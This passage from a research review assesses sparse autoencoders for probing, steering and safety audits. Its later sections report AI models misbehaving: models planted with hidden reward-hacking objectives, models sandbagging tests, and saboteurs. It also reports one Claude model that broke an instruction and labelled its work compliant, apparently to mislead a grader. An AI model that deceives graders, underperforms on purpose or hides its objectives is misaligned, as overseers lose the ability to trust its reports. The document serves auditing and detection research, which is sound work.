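The tests of training and of close variants used one layer of one language model, Gemma 2 2B. In the tests of training, each dictionary was trained only once. The tests of close variants used three runs per variant, the fewest that allow the calculation, and those runs were short, at 300 million tokens. Chanin measured reseed noise on four dictionaries from three model families and found the same general pattern, but the standard deviations differed by up to a factor of about two. The thresholds in the table are therefore rules of thumb for any other dictionary.

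The comparison with known features used 35 SAEs, but all of them had 4,096 latents and were trained on one kind of artificial data, which Chanin had helped to design. The ranking of SAE designs on that data changes with dictionary width, and the benchmarks' correlations with the ground truth may change too.

The audit left out absorption, which diagnoses a single fault, and unlearning, which needs a different kind of model. A metric that passed may still not be valid on a real language model. Even SAE Probes tests only the encoder, so someone who plans to edit a model with a dictionary's directions would also need a test like RAVEL. They would need enough training runs to show that the difference isn't due to chance.

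## Contests between dictionaries and simpler methods on practical tasks

Even if one dictionary is reliably better than another, a simpler method may be better than both. Suppose one dictionary detects French text with 85% accuracy and another with 80%, but a classifier that uses the model's raw activations reaches 95%. Someone who only wants to detect French text would do better with the classifier, though the difference between the dictionaries might still interest someone who wants to improve them. In 2025 several groups compared dictionaries with simpler methods, and the simpler methods usually performed better.

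### What makes a baseline fair

Researchers call the simpler method in such a comparison a baseline. To detect a concept, they usually use a linear probe on the model's activations as the baseline. To make a model write about a concept, a user can ask for it in the prompt or fine-tune the model on examples.

A fair baseline gets the same labelled examples and as much tuning as the dictionary. Researchers also have to choose their settings before they see the test results. If they try probes on 20 dictionaries and report only the best test score, that score may beat the baseline's by luck.

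An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so the latents can't contain information that the activation lacks. Any advantage from probing them has to come from how they arrange that information. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 entries, and a linear probe learns a weight for each. If one latent tracks the concept, a probe on that latent needs only one weight, which should help most when labelled examples are scarce or unreliable.

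### Probing on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) looked for this advantage in 113 yes-or-no tasks, which later became the basis of the SAE Probes benchmark. The tasks include deciding whether a named athlete plays basketball and whether a headline appeared on the front page. The main experiments used the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

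The SAE probes were k-sparse probes on 16 or 128 latents from a Gemma Scope dictionary. The baselines were logistic regression (the standard linear probe) and four other common classifiers, all trained on raw activations. The score was the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing).

To imitate a real user's choice, the team picked the method with the best validation AUC and recorded its AUC on separate test data. They did this once with only the baselines and once with the SAE probes added. Adding a method can lower the test AUC. For example, if logistic regression scores 0.90 in validation and 0.89 on the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87, the user will pick the SAE probe and get a test AUC 0.02 lower.

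With plenty of balanced data, users would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance would have fallen slightly. The team then made the tasks harder in four ways:

| Difficulty | Range tested | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful average gain |
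| Wrong labels | Up to 50% of training labels flipped | No meaningful average gain |
| Shifted inputs | Eight datasets, some with translated text | Often worse than logistic regression |

In the last two cases the validation data would have been misleading, so the team compared logistic regression directly with a single SAE probe.

A latent for the phrase "living room" detected it in English with an AUC of 0.99, but the score fell to 0.64 when the team translated the text into French, because the latent did not fire on the French phrase at all. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes, like SAEs, fail at compositional generalisation, the ability to handle familiar concepts in new combinations.

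Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest value in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baseline still used only the last token, and the share fell to 8.7% once they added a baseline that learned which tokens to use. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this as a recurring pattern, in which promising results for SAEs disappeared after the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline.

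These results don't show that the latents are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a model's true features might give a probe only a small advantage.

### Detecting harmful intent

Also in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on a single safety task, detecting harmful requests in users' prompts. Their 4,046 training prompts included harmful requests with jailbreaks (additions meant to get past a model's safeguards) and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous instruction contains. Another 3,850 prompts came from different collections and used jailbreaks and disguises absent from training.

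The team expected a probe on a few latents to do well on these unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less likely to learn accidental patterns. But a linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B's chat version scored an AUC of 0.999 on them. No single latent could fit even the training data. About 20 latents together could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts.

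To test whether the dictionary had lost relevant information, the team trained linear probes on its reconstructions. On familiar prompts, these probes scored less than 0.002 below probes trained on the original activations, but on unfamiliar prompts they scored 0.048 below. Testing only on familiar prompts would have missed most of this drop.

The comparison put SAEs at a disadvantage in two ways. The baseline was almost perfect, so an SAE probe could at best tie with it. The team had also used an SAE to clean the data, which presumably helped the linear probe too. A latent for question marks separated the two classes well, which led the researchers to realise that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They removed this and similar differences before the final comparison.

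Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the dictionary had failed to learn a concept of harmful intent or the model has no single such concept. Either way, they took the result as evidence against SAEs as a practical tool for such tasks, and gave fundamental SAE research lower priority. They said the probing result alone would not have been enough, and their other reasons included the 113-dataset study by Kantamneni and colleagues, the unlearning results of Farrell and colleagues, and the steering results described below. Some of these studies are not independent of Google DeepMind, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda also worked on the 113-dataset study and Conmy on the unlearning study.

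The team still expected SAEs to be useful in some situations, especially for exploring unexplained behaviour. It recommended that future work concentrate more on known faults, such as absorption, and less on improving the fidelity-sparsity curve.

### Steering and detection in AxBench

Steering means changing what a model writes by editing its activations, usually by adding a direction to them. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning on two Gemma 2 chat models. For each of two layers per model, the researchers took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. Another language model wrote 144 training examples for each concept.

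In the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions while a method pushes it towards a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A judge model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets 3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5 overall. A zero on any part makes the overall score zero, so an answer that mentions bridges throughout but ignores the user's question scores zero.

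The table gives averages over the four layers. Difference-in-means subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it. ReFT-r1, which the team introduced, learns one direction for both detection and steering.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
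| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The two SAE rows suggest that poor descriptions caused most of the failure in detection. Using the labelled examples to choose a latent closed about 90% of the gap to difference-in-means. Even then the SAE barely beat a classifier that only counted words.

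Choosing latents with labels did not improve steering. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but steered worse than the SAE. A direction that detects a concept well can therefore be poor at producing it, and a dictionary's probing score may not help someone who wants to steer.

The concepts came from the dictionary's own descriptions, so each concept had a latent whose description matched it. But if the description was wrong, steering with that latent would push the model towards one concept while the test graded it on another. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs' poor performance partly reflects the quality of the descriptions.

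### Finding a model's intermediate steps

Prompting can't show where in a model a calculation takes place. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark, includes a test of locating calculations, which is closer to what dictionaries are meant for. The researchers propose an intermediate variable that the model might compute, then use each method to look for the part of the activation that holds it.

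Their example is the carried digit in 17 + 25. Since 7 + 5 exceeds 9, the model should carry a 1 and answer 42. The problem 30 + 47 has no carry. If a method has found the part of the activation that represents the carry, copying that part from the second problem into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

The team used Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries and selected latents with a trained mask, as SAEBench does for RAVEL. They also trained the same kind of mask on the activation's raw coordinates, which makes the comparison between latents and coordinates a close one. Distributed alignment search, a supervised method, instead learned new directions for each variable. The table gives percentages averaged over the layers of Gemma 2 2B.

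| Variable | Supervised directions | Raw coordinates | SAE latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer, questions about colours | 77 | 63 | 51 | 44 |
| Position of the right answer, school science questions | 76 | 63 | 54 | 43 |
| Country of a city | 57 | 53 | 49 | 49 |
| Language of a city | 62 | 54 | 53 | 45 |
| Carried digit | 31 | 33 | 32 | 29 |

SAE latents were clearly worse than raw coordinates on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the cities. The arithmetic results for this model were at chance, so they don't help compare the methods. In Llama 3.1 8B, which showed some sign of a carried digit, the supervised method scored 54, raw coordinates 47 and SAE latents 38.

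The supervised method's lead is unsurprising, since it could learn directions for the exact variable in the test. The SAEs' loss to raw coordinates is more damaging, because researchers adopted dictionaries on the assumption that single coordinates are poor units. The supervised method also depends on directions that are not aligned with the coordinates, so its success suggests that better directions exist and the SAEs did not isolate them. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with nonlinear components improved substantially on the earlier results in a later competition on the same benchmark.

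### Choosing latents by their effects

Defenders of SAE steering argue that AxBench used the wrong latents. Some latents respond to a concept in the input but have little influence on what the model writes. Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov therefore proposed selecting latents by an "output score", which measures their effect on the model's output.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested this score and one of their own, which measures how much amplifying a latent changes the model's probabilities for its most likely next tokens. They used AxBench's steering test on SAEs for three models:

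| Latents used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those sampled | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in token probabilities | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selection roughly doubled the scores, so the average over all latents understates how well the best ones steer. But selection also changes which concepts are tested, and a latent that steers well toward cakes doesn't help someone who wants the model to write about bridges. Wang and colleagues also tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the group that steered best, which probably makes their results somewhat optimistic. Even the selected latents scored far below the 0.70–1.08 that prompting reached in AxBench, although the concepts were different.

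Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer a stronger reply in *Steering LLMs?* because they also replaced the descriptions. They ran posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums through Gemma 2 9B and matched latents to the tags users had given the posts, such as "baseball". They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts, applied the output score and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but below prompting.

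Removing the output score made only a modest difference, so accurate labels seem to have mattered more than selecting latents by their effect. SAE steering came close to prompting on the same tags in the part of the score that measures whether the concept appears. This is good evidence that the labels were correct and that the latents influence the concepts they were matched to.

The claim of parity with LoRA is weaker because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA scores from AxBench instead of running LoRA on their own tags. Prompting did better on these simpler tags than on AxBench's concepts, and LoRA might have too. Wu and colleagues describe choosing the steering strength separately for each concept in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen did the same, but believed that AxBench had used one strength for every concept.

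Whether prompting is a fair comparison depends on the purpose. Companies train chat models to follow instructions, so a user who only wants text about baseball is better off asking for it. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call steering a kind of "controlled damage" that is less useful in production. But prompting can't replace steering for a researcher who wants to check that a latent stands for baseball.

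### Whether the dictionaries were too weak

Some contests used SAEs that were poorly suited to the task. AxBench steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with SAEs trained on the base version, because no others were available. Google DeepMind's original dictionaries were not trained on the chat model's own replies. Smith and colleagues trained them further on conversations that included such replies, which closed about half the gap to the linear probe in detecting harmful intent. The poor fit therefore explained part of the gap, but retraining the SAEs from scratch on conversations did no better than the further training.

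Sparsity is a less convincing explanation for the dictionaries' poor results. Jørgensen and Hansen noted that AxBench used dictionaries with a fairly high L0 because Neuronpedia had descriptions for those, but in their own experiments, sparser dictionaries did not steer noticeably better. For probing, Kantamneni and colleagues found that a higher L0 gave better results and used the highest available at each width.

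Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their probing tests with eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, using SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues had trained. Later designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* concludes that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks. These contests did not include the most recent methods, such as BeFOND, so a better dictionary could still change the result.

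### Finding concepts that nobody specified

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) accept the negative results but argue that those results concern the wrong kind of task. In probing, steering and unlearning, someone names a concept in advance and the method acts on it. They argue that an SAE is most useful when the task is to find the concept. Three of the five authors later proposed the theory of atomic features.

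A researcher may want to know what makes people click on a headline. A linear probe can predict clicks, but the researcher must then work out what it has learned. With an SAE, the researcher can find the latents that best predict clicks and read their descriptions, one of which might be "surprise". This can be useful even if the concept is familiar, as long as the researcher did not already know it was the relevant one. Peng and colleagues cite successful work of this kind on headlines and on speeches in the US Congress. They also cite Anthropic's studies of the concepts a model uses when it adds numbers or plans a line of poetry.

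The question-mark latent in Google DeepMind's training data is a small example of such a discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues had similar successes but then found simpler methods could match them. In a dataset of human and AI text, an SAE latent for punctuation showed that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. The team later ran an ordinary linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

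They found something similar in a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent often conflicted with the labels, and the sentences it flagged often did contain errors. A linear probe also found such sentences. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, their majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. On those sentences the single latent was considerably more accurate than the linear probe, which had been trained on the faulty labels.

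SAEs have a plausible advantage in discovery, but researchers have tested discovery much less than detection. Kantamneni and colleagues grant that a probe finds only one combined pattern, while a dictionary can separate several. A fair contest would apply dictionaries and other discovery methods to the same data, and count how many of each method's findings hold up on new data. The other methods could include clustering the texts or asking a language model what distinguishes them. Audits of models with planted problems come closer to this kind of test.

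The two kinds of method can also work together. Someone who discovers an important concept with an SAE can then collect labelled examples of it and train a linear probe to monitor it. The SAE's latent doesn't have to be the best detector of the concept, because the dictionary is only needed to find it once.

### Whether benchmark scores predict usefulness

If dictionaries with better benchmark scores were also more useful in practice, people could choose between them without testing each one on every task. Wang and colleagues checked whether more readable dictionaries are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs, covering five designs and six sparsity levels for each of three models, and measured readability with SAEBench and steering with AxBench.

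They compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation. For every pair of SAEs, one checks whether the more readable one also steers better:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs that agree} - \text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Kendall's τ was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that agree is (1 + τ)/2, or about 65%, so the less readable SAE steered better in roughly 1,400 of the 4,005 pairs.

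Many of those pairs compare SAEs for different language models, which nobody choosing a dictionary for one model needs to do. Within a single model the correlation averaged 0.33, so the more readable SAE steered better about two times in three. The relationship also varied with sparsity:

| L0 | Rank correlation | Pairs in which the more readable SAE steered better |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 77% |
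| 80 | 0.35 | 68% |
| 160 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 320 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 520 | −0.22 | 39% |
| 820 | −0.05 | 48% |

Each row is based on only 15 SAEs, so chance alone would often produce correlations of up to about 0.37, positive or negative. Only the result at an L0 of 50 clearly differs from zero.

The paper claims that the link between readability and usefulness disappears for the latents that steer best, but its evidence is a correlation of −0.07 between readability and the percentage gain from selecting latents, not the final steering score. An SAE that improves from 0.10 to 0.20 gains 100%, while one that improves from 0.20 to 0.35 gains 75% and still steers better. The finding therefore doesn't show that readability is irrelevant once someone has selected good latents.

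Noise may also hide part of the relationship between readability and steering. The steering score for each SAE came from 100 latents and five test instructions per latent, and random errors in either score pull the correlation towards zero. However, someone choosing a dictionary has only the noisy scores to work with.

Suppose two dictionaries for the same model have readability scores of 0.84 and 0.80. Based on Wang and colleagues' figures, choosing the first for steering would be right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The score is worth using if nothing else is available, but a small trial would be more informative. The user could steer with both dictionaries on a few dozen concepts that matter for the job. Trying a plain prompt on the same concepts would also show whether either dictionary is worth using.

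## Safety audits: games with planted problems and use on real models

In the probing and steering contests, each method tried to detect or produce a concept named in advance. A safety auditor doesn't have a named concept to look for, and questioning the model may not reveal a hidden problem. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model that hides a property during testing produces the same test results as a model that never had it. Auditors therefore have a reason to look at a model's activations, and a feature dictionary is one way to read them.

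An auditing game turns this task into a test with a known answer. One group plants a problem in a model, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it with a set of tools and limited time. A judge then compares their conclusions with the planted problem. If investigators find the problem more often with a tool than without it, the tool has helped.

The result of an auditing game depends on whether the dictionary has a relevant latent with an accurate description, and whether the investigator notices that latent among thousands and works out what it means. Most benchmarks test only the dictionary and its descriptions, so an auditing game comes closest to measuring usefulness for safety. However, a planted problem may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

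### Four human teams

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave four teams a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from its reward model, the system that rates answers during training. The model had been trained on invented research about flaws that reward models supposedly share, and had learned to exploit many of them. Some of the resulting habits were harmless, such as adding chocolate to recipes. The teams had to find the objective behind these habits.

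Three of the four teams succeeded. They could study the model with SAEs, query it and search its training data, while the team that failed could only query it. Seth and Sankarapu cite the game as a success for interpretability. But the losing team lacked both the interpretability tools and the training data, so its failure doesn't show which of the two mattered.

People can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer afterwards. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), AI agents replaced the human teams. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that those agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one whose training text left out the invented research.

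Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that an SAE may work in this game mainly as a complicated search engine. The SAE can form a latent for the invented research only if its training text includes that research, and the passages that activate the latent most strongly will then be the planted documents. An auditor with access to those documents can find them with an ordinary search. In a later version of the game, agents that could search only the early training text often searched for "reward model" or something similar and found the documents almost immediately.

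### AuditBench

A game with a single planted aim can't show how well a tool works in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B, planting each of 14 behaviours in four versions of the model. The versions differed in whether the model learned the behaviour from documents or from sample conversations, and in how strongly the model resisted questions about the behaviour. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others, such as a bias towards one country's interests in policy discussions, appear only in particular settings.

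The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses about the planted behaviour. The run counted as a success if another model judged that any of the guesses described that behaviour. Each tool had 16 runs on each target, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

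The best tools changed how the agent prompted the target. In text completion, the target continued raw text instead of answering as an assistant. In user sampling, the target wrote the user's next message. In prefilling, the agent chose the first words of the target's reply. In the "assisted" versions, a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs, ran them all and returned the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
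|---|---|
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without assistance | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The team's shorter account from March 2026 gives about 37% for chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues later corrected a fault in the data for some of the models, retrained them and repeated all the experiments, so the newer figures are the ones to use.

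For the SAE tool, they used a dictionary that Goodfire had released for the original Llama model. They ran 50 general prompts through each target and took the 50 most active latents on each token. They then removed latents with purely grammatical or low-level descriptions, along with tokens whose latents had no common theme. The agent received the remaining descriptions, which helped it little on any of the four types of target.

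SAEs were one of five tools that used the target's activations. The others were two forms of steering, the logit lens (which reads a provisional next-token prediction from a middle layer) and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. Their average effect depended on the type of target:

| How the target learned the behaviour | Resistance to questions | Average effect of the five tools |
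|---|---|---|
| Documents | Lower | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Lower | Almost none, at about 34% |
| Documents | Higher | Success fell by 3.5 percentage points |
| Conversations | Higher | Success fell by 3.8 percentage points |

These averages understate the better tools because they include steering towards honesty, which hurt results on every type of target. But even the assisted prompting tools helped little with the hardest targets, which had learned from conversations and strongly resisted questions. No tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points on those targets.

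The best case for SAEs was a model biased against AI regulation. The agent identified the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAEs. The active latents concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias showed. Other tools worked better on the same model. Activation oracles succeeded in 14 of 16 runs, and assisted prefilling and assisted text completion each succeeded in 15.

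If SAEs made no difference, a gap as large as 1 against 8 would occur less than 1% of the time. However, Sheshadri and colleagues picked this model from 56, and it was one of the 12 on which they had developed their tools, including the filter for SAE latents. The relevant descriptions make it likely that the SAE helped here, but the size of the improvement is probably not typical.

### From evidence to a correct answer

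Running the agent is expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues first tested each tool without it. In one test, a model read the tool's output and guessed the hidden behaviour. In another, a model that knew the behaviour judged whether at least a tenth of the outputs were strong evidence of it. Some tools did well on these tests but did not help the agent, a problem the team calls the tool-to-agent gap.

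One cause is that agents often don't use the tools they are given. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the unassisted text-completion tool, they never called it. Agents with this tool succeeded in only about 15% of runs on behaviours that the assisted version reliably revealed.

A tool can also draw an agent away from a method that works. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used those questions to ask about ideas from the summaries. They found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents with chat alone, but they found a strong concern for animals in only 37 runs, compared with 60.

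Investigators can also see relevant evidence and still not form the right hypothesis. One target cheated on programming tasks that it couldn't solve. The SAE tool returned latents for the input and output formats of competition problems, which are closely related to the cheating, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Someone who already knows the answer will easily see that such latents are relevant, so a test that gives the judge the answer overstates how useful a dictionary will be to an investigator.

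A simple calculation shows how much these losses can hide. Suppose a dictionary returns useful evidence on 80% of targets, the agent examines that evidence in half of its runs, and it reaches the right answer from it one time in four. The dictionary then leads to success in

$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.25 = 10\%$$

of runs. A better dictionary that returns useful evidence on 90% of targets raises this to 11.25%. With 896 runs per tool and success rates near 36%, two tools have to differ by about 4 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so AuditBench would probably miss the improvement. An agent that interpreted the evidence correctly half the time would double the figure to 20% with the original dictionary.

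The poor result for SAEs in AuditBench therefore comes from one dictionary, one set of descriptions, one filter and one fairly small investigator model. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the way a tool presents its output to matter less as agents improve. But they had already filtered the SAE output several times because the raw lists were too long and noisy for an agent to use.

### Games with innocent models

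Every AuditBench target has a hidden problem, and the agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. In a real audit, false alarms are harmful, and the model may have no hidden problem. For this reason, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included models that were not sandbagging. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. The UK AI Security Institute ran the exercise with FAR.AI, a research organisation, and Anthropic.

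One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, on some tests. To win, another team had to give each sandbagging model a probability of at least 90%, give each innocent model no more than 50%, and support its accusations with understandable evidence. The second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using linear probes for deception. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one that was sandbagging and accusing all three innocent ones. After another 80 hours, in which it could also train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

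The investigators tried SAEs only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues list SAEs among the methods that "showed promise", but found no strong evidence that the investigators would have won with them. They also warn that success after the answer is known is weak evidence of what investigators would have found without it. Linear probes correctly flagged one model during the game, but they also flagged other models because of harmless oddities.

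Training a model on a single correct answer to a test question restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. A laboratory that only wants an accurate test score may not need a dictionary or any other way of reading activations.

A later exercise had a much better result on easier targets. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, used the methods that Anthropic applies before releasing a model. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three sabotaging models and did not flag either of the two that were not saboteurs. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide, so the result mainly shows that the process can catch a model that does little to hide.

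### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe an activation in ordinary sentences instead of a list of latents. An NLA consists of two models that start as copies of the language model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor tries to reproduce the activation from this description alone. The team trains both models to reduce the squared error between the original activation and the reconstruction, much as in SAE training. For three Claude models, the reconstructions explained 60–80% of the variance.

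This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The team keeps them readable by first training the verbaliser to write summaries, then penalising large departures from that starting point. False claims remain common. For example, an NLA may mention a king who doesn't appear in a text about Korean history. Claims are right more often when they are about the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recur on neighbouring tokens rather than appearing only once.

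Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then used Marks's model to compare NLAs with other tools, including SAEs. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover that the model's odd behaviors exploited known flaws in reward models.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Improved success | No reliable improvement |
| Early training text only | No improvement | No reliable improvement |
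| All training data | Improved success | No reliable improvement |

Agents equipped with an NLA beat those equipped with an SAE, which were among the baselines. The SAE had latents for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none that clearly represented flaws in reward models. The NLA's descriptions sometimes named the invented research directly. Agents that could search the early training text, which contained that research, did well without either tool. Agents with access to all the training data did worse, because they mostly searched the later stages, where they expected a problem to arise.

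The comparison was fair in that both tools read the same layer and the team trained both on general text without the invented research. But the NLA started as a copy of the target model, so it already contained some of the target's information about that research, while the SAE could learn only from activations on the general text. This is an advantage of NLAs, since an auditor who has the model's weights can make the same copy, though it means the NLA's better result didn't come only from reading the activations better.

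The grading rules and the choice of layer may also have affected the size of the win. The team changed the rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, after finding that the older rules undervalued it. It checked the new rules against 22 hand-graded reports and finalized them before scoring all the runs. The layer mattered because NLAs trained on a later one did not mention reward models. The comparison also included only one SAE, and a better one might have done more.

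NLAs also need much more compute. Writing hundreds of tokens about each activation becomes impractical for transcripts of more than about 10,000 tokens, while an SAE can process every token with little compute. An auditor with millions of transcripts could use an SAE to choose which passages to examine with an NLA, although none of these games tested that combination.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

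Planted problems may be easier to find than natural ones because the training that creates them leaves traces. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested SAEs, NLAs and activation oracles on behaviour that nobody had planted. Their method has four steps:

1. They collect 30 replies to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and an AI agent picks out unexpected behaviour.
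2. The agent edits the prompt in various ways, collects 30 new replies each time and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
3. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the original transcript and estimates the probability that a particular edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points.
4. They repeat the prediction with an interpretability tool and check whether it improves.

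In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. The function's inputs were misleadingly named "max" and "min". After the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 replies. The predictor therefore had to identify the names as the cause of the error.

The predictor could make five requests to the SAE tool. Each request covered up to 32 tokens and returned descriptions of the 15 most active latents on each token. The tool used dictionaries from Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma and a public BatchTopK SAE for Qwen3-8B.

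No tool improved the predictions for either model. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the SAE changed the AUC by −0.005. With more or fewer requests and tokens, the change ranged from −0.005 to +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. Predictors from OpenAI and Google gave similar results. A weak investigator is therefore not the only reason that SAEs fail to help.

The tools usually described the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, both of which the predictor could already see in the transcript, but not the connection between them. Among claims whose edit changed the behaviour, the NLA's descriptions stated a cause in only 0.6% of cases.

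Karvonen and colleagues contrast this with games in which such tools had helped. Planting a behaviour often leaves a concept active that is unrelated to the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. In natural behaviour, the cause is often an ordinary part of the prompt. This is a good reason to suspect that auditing games overstate how useful the tools are on real models. But the contrast fits activation oracles better than SAEs, which had given little benefit in AuditBench too.

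The test is a limited substitute for an audit. Anyone who can run the model can answer these particular questions without a dictionary, by making the edit and observing the result. The researchers also kept only behaviour with a clear cause that an edit could isolate, and they did not let the predictor steer the model. They regard failure on this test as a bad sign for harder cases where no edit can give a clean answer, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed a model's behaviour.

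### Use on real models

Companies use these tools on new models, although results from the games have not established how useful the tools are. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe several cases from Anthropic's pre-release assessments. The cases differ mainly in how well other evidence supported each explanation.

| Behaviour | Explanation suggested by the NLA | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
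| An early Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian or other languages | The model had decided that the user's first language was not English | The team found faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers |
| Opus 4.6 ignored a wrong result from a calculation tool | It had already worked out the answer | SAE latents showed the same early calculation |
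| Claude Mythos Preview broke an instruction and labelled its work as compliant | It was trying to mislead a grader | A related experiment on Opus 4.6, in which editing the NLA's description changed the model's answers |

SAEs contributed directly to the second case. The user asked for a sum whose answer was 491, and the team had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. To check the NLA's explanation, the team traced how SAE latents affected the final answer. Latents for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem, and they influenced the answer more than a latent for the tool's result did. The dictionary helped test an explanation the team already had, which is easier than finding a hidden problem without a lead.

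The language case has the strongest support, because the faulty training examples exist whether or not the NLA's descriptions were accurate. Answers to many other questions can't be checked against independent evidence like this. As Karvonen and colleagues note, Anthropic used interpretability tools in its reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 to look for unspoken awareness of being tested and unspoken reasoning about graders. The reports mostly present these findings with warnings about how far to trust them.

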